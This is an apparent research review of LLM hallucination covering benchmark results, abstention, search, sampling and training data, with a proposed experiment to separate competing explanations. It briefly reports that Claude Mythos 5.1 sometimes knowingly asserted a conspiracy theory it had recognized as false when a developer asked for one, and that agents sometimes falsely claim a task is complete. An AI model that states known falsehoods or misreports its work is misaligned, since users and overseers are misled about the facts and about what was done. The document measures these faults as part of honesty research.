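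Scores also depend on who runs the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests before release, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale, while Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 43. Anthropic used only the public questions, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since public and private scores are nearly identical on the newer version of the test. Some of the gap may come from Fable's safeguards, which pass certain questions to other models, and some may come from differences in prompts or grading. Because two tests of the same weights differed by 14 points, small score differences between models don't mean much.

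### Answering less often

Comparing models with similar accuracy shows how much difference declining to answer can make. Artificial Analysis published the first two columns below. The others are calculated from them, so rounding could shift the hallucination rates by several points.

| Model | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | 86% |
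| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 16 | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer questions) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Artificial Analysis tested the two Gemini models in the table on the same version of the benchmark. Their accuracy differs by only one point, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined another 19 questions in every 100 at random, it would have lost about 11 correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only about one fewer, so it seems to have had some signal of which answers were likely to be wrong. It could instead have declined less selectively and learned enough new facts to make up for the lost answers, but that would be quite a coincidence.

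In a later snapshot from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than both, but its net score was 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, similarly ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one.

Benchmark scoring may be starting to change what developers aim for. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much unless the main benchmarks stop penalizing abstention. They quote a 2025 review which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". But by September 2026, lower hallucination could raise a model's place in a general ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' overall intelligence index,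 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attributes the gains to "lower hallucinations and stronger agentic capabilities". This fits Kalai and colleagues' proposal, but it doesn't show that Google made the model more cautious because of the ranking.

Anthropic's models haven't steadily become more cautious. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, describes reducing hallucination as a core training objective for that model. Yet Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. If the two models know about the same amount, roughly half of the extra answers must have been right, compared with only about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's extra answers on SimpleQA. Whether the change was an improvement depends on the penalty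 for errors. The two models score almost the same if each error loses one point, but Mythos 5 would score higher if each error lost three.

### Supplying documents

Search lowers the first factor in the formula by giving the model answers it would otherwise lack. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools helped on a set of factual tests developed by Google, but that accuracy stayed below 50% on tasks involving images, where the model is given at least part of the evidence. Google's own model leads the benchmark, so the ranking should be treated with some caution.

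A model given a document may still use it incorrectly. Magesh and colleagues found this kind of error in legal research tools in 2024, and newer tests still check for it. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of 120 legal tasks, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the documents supplied for the task and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This test counts unsupported statements about the supplied documents, whereas AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers given from memory.

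Anthropic measures a related fault, input hallucination, in which a model invents or materially misrepresents the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. Other AI models ran about 4,100 investigations of each Claude model, most of them containing many conversations, and the behaviour was scored on a scale up to 10. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models. The score combines how often the fault occurs with how serious it is, so it can't be compared with a percentage from AA-Omniscience.

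Research on models that read images suggests two reasons why errors remain even when the model has the evidence. Liu and colleagues describe HallusionBench, a benchmark that separates cases where the model misreads the picture from cases where what it learned from text overrides the picture. They see a parallel with search, where a retrieved document can conflict with the model's memory. A better search engine wouldn't fix either problem, because the model already has the evidence.

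### Adding knowledge

Larger models can store more facts. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that this might be due to its size, since Elon Musk had said it had 3 trillion parameters. But Anthropic's models had the highest net scores because of their low hallucination rate, and even those scores were only slightly above zero. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67, although size is only one of many things that changed during that year.

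Size doesn't make a model more willing to decline to answer, since some tiny models have low hallucination rates and some large ones have high rates. Yeom and colleagues also found that larger assistants can be more certain when they are wrong.

More training data is an obvious remedy for facts a model has never seen. But Gemini-3-Pro had already stored nearly all the obscure Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so its larger problem was recall. Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model can fail on information that was in its training data but wasn't properly emphasized, so how developers organize the data may matter as well as how much they use.

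Adding facts late in training can increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) with new information at first reduced hallucination but later increased it. Training a model to state facts it hasn't yet learned may also train it to answer when it lacks the information. The support account predicts that covering more facts should help, so it doesn't explain the later increase.

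Longer reasoning can also help a model recall facts it has stored. On the current AA-Omniscience, raising Fable 5.2's reasoning setting from "high" to its maximum increased accuracy from 77% to 79% and reduced wrong answers from about 13% to 12%. These gains are small, but the "high" setting already allows a lot of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would do with none.

### Changing how the program samples

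A sampling program with temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low temperatures favour the most probable token. Kalai and colleagues mention a survey that lists randomness in sampling among the causes of hallucination. Lowering the temperature helps if the right answer is already the most probable one.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and two wrong ones 30% and 20%, and each answer is a single token. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which raises the right answer to about 66%. If a wrong answer has the 50% instead, the right one has 30% and "I don't know" has 20%, the same setting raises the wrong answer to about 66% and cuts "I don't know" to about 11%. At temperatures close to zero, the model in the second case would give the wrong answer almost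 every time.

If a model considers all 365 birthdays equally likely, they remain equally likely at any temperature above zero. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 95% would keep 347 of the dates, at least 346 of them wrong.

Better ways of choosing among a model's answers haven't helped much either, at least on factual questions. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, taking the most common of 1,000 answers hardly improved accuracy.

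Lowering the temperature can also hide an error. Farquhar and colleagues treat disagreement between samples as a warning sign. At a very low temperature the samples nearly always agree, so an answer that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives looks certain.

A more ambitious way to reshape the distribution is to have someone label the model's outputs as valid or invalid during training. Kalai and colleagues describe a 2018 algorithm that does this and can minimize hallucinations with a reasonable amount of data, but it isn't computationally efficient.

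### From cure to cause

A remedy for hallucination can work without removing the cause. Training a model to decline to answer prevents a false answer whether the fact was missing from its training data, the fact was stored but hard to recall, or the probability of the correct answer was split among several wordings. The fall in wrong answers is therefore consistent with nearly every explanation of why models hallucinate.

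How selectively a model declines is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost very few right answers by being more cautious. Since it is about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, this suggests that a model of that accuracy can have the information needed to avoid many of Gemini 3 Pro's errors. That supports the guessing explanation over the idea that models can't detect their own ignorance. So does Anthropic's report of "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The fault in those cases lay partly in how the model expressed its uncertainty, but that doesn't explain why it was unsure.

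Search also leaves the cause ambiguous. When it improves an answer, the retrieved document may have supplied a fact the model lacked, or it may have helped the model recall a fact it had stored.

Search can also hide how often a model guesses. Suppose two assistants answer correctly whenever search finds the right document, but search fails on 10% of questions and neither assistant knows those answers. If one has Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 91% and the other Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 49%, they will give false answers to about 9% and 5% of all questions. Both are right 90% of the time, so an accuracy test with search would not distinguish them. But the first still guesses nearly every time it lacks the answer, and would do much worse if the search tool broke.

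If more training data reduces hallucination, the cause is still unclear, as it is with search. The data may have supplied facts the model lacked, or repeated facts it had stored but couldn't easily recall. A larger model may also store more facts or recall them more easily.

Failed remedies can be better evidence about the cause of hallucination than successful ones. If a model has the right document and still gives the wrong answer, a missing fact can't be the whole explanation. If an error persists when the program always picks the most probable token, random sampling didn't cause it. But a remedy may also fail because someone applied it badly, for example by giving the model a document too long or confusing for it to use.

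A new model version can also make more errors of one kind and fewer of another. Compared with Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers from memory and more often said things it had identified as false, but it misrepresented its inputs less. Anthropic tested the second of these with MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. When a developer's instructions called for a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, Mythos 5.1 sometimes recognized in its reasoning that the claim was false but went along with it because it judged the request to be low-harm. Supplying a document about the moon landing wouldn't fix that, because the model already had the fact. Anyone who attributes all false statements to a single cause would have to explain why one kind became less common while the others became more common.

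### When admitting ignorance isn't enough

Liu and colleagues point out that an agent can admit it is unsure and still fail at its task, which is also an objection to treating abstention as the cure. A model that abstains stops making false claims, but its internal picture of the world is just as incomplete as before.

Liu and colleagues describe a setting in which an agent can see an object only after it has picked up a lamp or opened a door. If the agent describes the object before then, it has hallucinated. Admitting that it can't see the object avoids the false claim, but it would do better to get the lamp or open the door. The remedy for this agent is to recognize what information is missing and find it.

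A small test by Martin Monperrus shows the same problem in ordinary questions. He asked models about himself and counted the incorrect facts in their replies. GPT-5.1 gave two, while several other models gave none. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognized figure of that name. Monperrus accepts that this was correct, since he isn't a public figure, but calls the lack of a biography "a different kind of failure". By his count, that reply and an accurate biography would both have zero hallucinations.

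This objection is right about usefulness, but abstention still has value. An agent that admits it hasn't finished gives the user a chance to step in, which a false claim of completion does not. Anthropic measures these false claims separately from input hallucinations. Some information is also unavailable to the agent, such as the birthday of a private person who has never published it, and "I don't know" is then the right answer.

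Liu and colleagues report that coding agents make far fewer errors when they train on the results of running code or check their work as they go. They add that these methods depend on the clear structure of software and don't readily carry over to areas without it. An agent can test whether a command exists by running it, but there is no equivalent check for most claims in a biography.

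## How to test the four accounts against model outputs

The four accounts make many of the same predictions, so most observations can't distinguish between all four. In the table below, an asterisk marks a prediction that another account in the same row shares. The confident-falsehood column includes the guessing argument because the definition alone makes no predictions. The last column covers the original human-impossibility view.

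| Observation | Confident falsehood | Failed retrieval | Support account | Human-impossibility account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about rare facts | More common than for well-known facts* | More common* | More common* | No prediction |
| Possible but false claims | Common when the model lacks the answer* | Common even when the model has the answer | Common when the model lacks the answer* | Not hallucinations |
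| Impossible claims | Rare, since such a guess never scores | No separate prediction* | No separate prediction* | About as common as unlikely but possible claims |
| Answers after a cue that adds no facts | No prediction* | Many errors disappear | Errors about unseen facts remain | No prediction* |
| Answers after the right document | Fewer errors* | Fewer errors* | Fewer errors* | Some probability stays on claims the document rules out |
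| Behaviour when abstention is rewarded | The model declines most where it is least sure | The model declines, but a cue would still bring out the answer | No prediction* | No prediction* |

Models make more errors about rare facts, but three of the four accounts predict this. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of papers to narrow ones with fewer than 50. For 16 models of known size, model size and the number of papers on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. On a rare topic, a model may never have seen the facts or may have stored them too weakly to recall, and in either case it may guess. Smith and colleagues favour weak storage. They suggest that a model stores more facts than it can keep apart, so a rarely repeated fact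 is lost to interference from the others.

How common a concept is doesn't always predict how often models get it wrong. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a medical concept is and how often models hallucinated when asked for its code. But the paper measured frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a concept that is common there may be rare in training text.

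### One experiment in full

An experiment to separate the accounts has to vary truth, possibility and frequency as independently as it can, and it needs a model whose training data is public. The OLMo-2 family, which has four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, is a good candidate. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) used 26 versions of each OLMo-2 model saved at different points in training. Researchers could also use these versions to test a model before and after it saw a particular fact.

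The experiment would have five steps:

1. Write 1,000 questions with short answers, and four claims for each. For a composer's birthplace, the claims might be that she was born in Vienna (true), in Graz (false but ordinary), on a moving train (false and unlikely) or in a city founded a century after her death (impossible). Some of the true claims should be ones people doubt, such as Sweden's 30 February. Otherwise truth and possibility would rise and fall together.
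2. Give people the background a stranger would have, such as the composer's dates, and ask them to rate from 0 to 100 whether each claim could be true. Leave out anyone who knows the answer, because they would rule out every false claim.
3. Count the training documents that state each claim, in any wording.
4. Measure the model's string probability for each claim. Then ask the open question 200 times and record how often the model asserts the claim and how often it declines to answer. Repeat this with a rule that wrong answers lose three points. Test recognition by offering the true answer among three ordinary false ones.
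5. Ask the questions the model got wrong again, first with a cue, such as the opening of a training document that stops before the answer, and then with the whole document.

Questions about things that don't exist are useful controls, because those things have a training frequency of zero and any specific answer about them is false. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat non-existent concepts much like rare ones.

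The analysis also needs a measure of the model's confidence in each claim. Researchers could show the model the claim in a separate conversation and record the probability it gives to "true". They shouldn't calculate confidence from the 200 answers, because it would then be the same as the assertion rate, and no other variable could improve the prediction.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment without human ratings in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They counted how often phrases from questions and answers occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, the public training data of a family of small models. Phrase counts alone were weak predictors of wrong answers. Adding them to string probability raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 59% to 73% on one set of questions, but by less than two points on two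 others. Even the large gain is uncertain, because a simple cut-off on string probability reached 64% on that set.

### What the regression would ask

A regression estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same. The outcome here is the log-odds of assertion, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the model asserts the claim on a given try. With invented coefficients, the result might be

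log-odds = −5 + 1 × truth + 0.8 × log₁₀(1 + documents) + 3 × confidence + 1.5 × possibility.

Truth is 1 or 0, and confidence and possibility run from 0 to 1. In this invented result, two false claims each have a confidence of 0.2, and no training document states either one. If people rate the possibility of one at 0.9, its log-odds of assertion are −3.05, so the model asserts it 4.5% of the time. If they rate the other at 0.1, its log-odds are −4.25, so the model asserts it 1.4% of the time. Human ratings would therefore still predict assertion after accounting for truth, frequency and confidence.

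If the model avoids the claims that people rule out, the two largely agree about what is impossible. This would count against the human-impossibility account, which holds that they disagree.

A coefficient of zero for possibility is harder to interpret. The next table shows invented assertion rates for 2,000 false claims that no training document states.

| Invented data | People call it possible | People call it impossible |
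|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | 2% (400 claims) | 2% (900 claims) |
| High model confidence | 10% (600 claims) | 10% (100 claims) |
| All claims | 6.8% | 2.8% |

Overall, the model asserts possible claims more than twice as often as impossible ones. At each level of confidence, however, the rates are equal, so the possibility coefficient falls to zero when confidence enters the regression. This happens because the model's confidence already reflects what people judged possible. This agreement also counts against the account, just as the first result did. The account requires a zero coefficient in a regression without confidence, which would mean that the model asserts impossible claims as often as possible ones. Researchers should therefore run the regression both with and without confidence.

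Other measurements could count against the other accounts:

- The guessing explanation, though not the definition of hallucination as confident falsehood, would be in trouble if the model repeated most of its wrong answers on nearly every try, with high confidence, and kept giving them when errors cost points.
- The internal version of the retrieval account would be in trouble if, on questions the model got wrong, it picked the true answer from four options only about 25% of the time and cues didn't help. The external version would be in trouble if the errors persisted with the right document in the prompt.
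- The support account would be in trouble if the base model made no more errors on kinds of fact with a higher singleton share, or if most of its errors concerned facts that many training documents state. The comparison has to be between kinds of fact, not individual facts.

Claims about the same composer aren't independent, so the analysis should group them by question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) took similar precautions in a study of 3,000 invented names and four models. Its main result barely changed when the regression controlled for prompt length and name length. It also held up when the regression controlled for another model's ratings of how real each name looked.

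### Confounds

Several other factors could create or hide a link between possibility and assertion. If a claim has several common wordings, its probability is split among them, as with "the United States" and "USA". Researchers can add up the probabilities of the wordings they think of and group the sampled answers by meaning. Counts from the training data have the same problem, because a search for "born in Vienna" misses a document that calls the composer "a native of Vienna". A phrase can also be common without anyone stating the claim. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers whose phrases were most frequent in the training data were often wrong, which they attribute to memorized or formulaic text.

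Length also affects string probability. Researchers often correct for it by averaging over tokens, but this can favour long names. Suppose "Graz" is one token with a probability of 20%, while another town's name has four tokens, the first at 1% and the rest at 99% because almost nothing else could follow. The whole name has a probability of about 1%, but its geometric mean per token is 31%, higher than that of "Graz". It is safer to compare claims of the same length than to correct for length afterwards.

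How well a claim fits the topic can also affect a model's output more than whether the claim is possible, as it did in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. If the impossible claims in the experiment fitted their topics better than the possible ones, the model would seem to ignore possibility when it was responding to fit. Each question therefore needs some impossible claims that fit the topic and some that don't, or a separate rating of how well each claim fits.

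Post-training changes the probabilities, so researchers should test the base model and the assistant separately. It can also teach the model false claims that were not in the original training data. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewarded models for correct final answers. In the reasoning that the models wrote before answering, 25–55% of sentences contained invented facts. After training, the models were much more likely to recall these inventions, including ones they had retracted in their reasoning, but not comparable facts that had played no part in the training. So even if a claim never appears in the original data, the assistant may have been trained on it during post-training. Researchers can rule this out only if the developers saved the text that the model generated at that stage.

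Developers of closed models don't disclose the training data, and they often withhold the models' probabilities too. Researchers can still measure assertion, recognition and abstention from the answers, but they can't estimate the rates of rare claims precisely. If a claim never appears in 200 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Most impossible claims would probably never appear in a sample that size, and only string probabilities could show which of them the model was more likely to assert.

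### Worlds with known rules

Questions about the real world need an answer key, and people may dispute it. Games avoid this problem because a program knows the whole state of the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, built tests of this kind by applying the reference-world definition to three settings:

- Gridworlds are simple maps of rooms, objects and hazards such as fire and floods. They have 839 questions.
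- Chess has about 350 questions. The positions come from real puzzles, followed by 14 random legal moves, so that a model can't rely on positions it has memorized.
- The terminal setting has 529 questions about long logs of an agent typing commands into a computer.

A fixed program marks the answers. The tested models are older than today's leading ones. The best overall was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, which had these error rates:

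| What the question requires | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is visible | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Remembering earlier states | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Recognising when the answer isn't available | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| Combining several pieces of evidence | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

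The gridworld errors about cause and effect are hard to explain by a missing document or fact. In one level, the model has to work out which tiles a flood will have covered a few steps later. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors there, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43% of the time. In another level, Opus 4.6 made more errors with a notice board that correctly explained the rules (42%) than without it (28%), whereas the external version of the retrieval account predicts fewer errors with the board.

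Some of these errors may not be hallucinations in the ordinary sense, since a wrong forecast about a flood looks more like a miscalculation than an invention. The same may be true of the chess errors. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 48% of the chess questions without reasoning and on 0.3% with it. Liu and colleagues gave models without reasoning only 256 tokens to answer in, while reasoning models had about 16,000 tokens to think in, so much of the gap may reflect how much working the model could do.

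The clearest support for the guessing explanation comes from questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. GPT-5.5 almost always identified these as unanswerable in gridworlds but gave a definite answer to nearly a quarter of them in terminal logs. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, wrote the terminal questions and rated how clear their answers were, so flawed questions may explain some of the difference.

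Researchers could adapt HalluWorld to the experiment above, although it doesn't record string probabilities or human ratings. In chess, "White's queen is on d4" may be false on this board but possible on another, whereas "White has nine pawns" is impossible on any legal board. Both claims can be checked exactly, and an unusual position is unlikely to appear in the training data. Gridworlds could reproduce the case of the unknown birthday. If the model hasn't seen a room, what it has seen neither supports nor rules out the claim that the room contains a key.

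Researchers have also used simulated worlds to test whether hallucination follows gaps in training data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video-prediction model on 427 hours of footage of simulated tasks. Its errors were concentrated in situations that the footage rarely covered. Busy scenes also raised all the signals the researchers used to warn of hallucination, much as a long sentence lowers string probability, so they divided the signals by the amount of motion. The concentration of errors in rare situations supports the idea that rarity causes them, but a model that predicts images may fail differently from one that answers questions.

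### Small models trained on invented facts

Researchers can control exactly how often a model sees each fact if they invent the facts and train the model on them. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on each person using sentence patterns not seen in training for that person, so a model couldn't succeed just by repeating a memorized sentence.

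At first, the models learned only how common each answer was overall. After a plateau, they began to learn facts about individuals. At the same point, they started giving overconfident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data, though with less confidence than for people who were. An ideal model would have kept using the overall frequencies for people outside the training data.

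Missing mass doesn't explain these errors, because the strangers weren't in the source that produced the training data. A likely reason is that training didn't penalize overconfidence about strangers once a model had seen every name in the training set, because no later biography contained a new one. Real training text keeps introducing new names, which may weaken the effect.

In their experiments with invented biographies, Miao and Kearns separately measured wrong answers to prompts such as a name followed by "birthday is" and false statements in biographies that the model wrote freely. The proposed experiment should also measure these errors separately. In T5-small, the late repetition reduced false statements in the freely written biographies but hardly changed the rate of wrong answers to prompts. The original Kalai-Vempala theorem concerns free writing, so a test that uses only questions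 could miss the effect it predicts.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used invented people to test a form of retrieval failure. They argue that a model may have learned every fact it needs but still follow the wrong association. In one example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart for a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was *not* associated with the All-Stars. It chooses Clapton, who was associated with them. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label is more strongly linked to Clapton in the training data, and that this link outweighs the "not".

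To test the idea, they invented 50 pairs of people with several facts in common, then further trained three existing models on data that linked one shared fact to one person more often than to the other. The models' preferences shifted towards the person more often linked to that fact. As the imbalance grew, the effect, measured in log-probability per token, rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2. Preference isn't the same as assertion, but the result suggests that the regression should include how often the training data supports the competing answer as well as the claim itself. Recognition tests also need care, because a model may recognise each fact separately and still fail to combine them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) makes a similar distinction between knowing the relevant facts and applying them to the question.

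Controlled training can also test the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace this assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each of these statements is 50% likely to be true, a model that asserts them makes one discovery for every false claim. If each is 20% likely, it makes one discovery for every four false claims.

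Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once (the singleton share). As this share rose, the models correctly proposed more materials that a public database had added only after the models' original training. When the researchers tested one of the models on unseen materials from the same source as its training data, both correct and false proposals increased with the singleton share. The share can therefore predict how much unseen content a model produces without showing how much of it is false. In the proposed experiment, researchers should include both true and false unseen claims, and check whether the human ratings help tell them apart.
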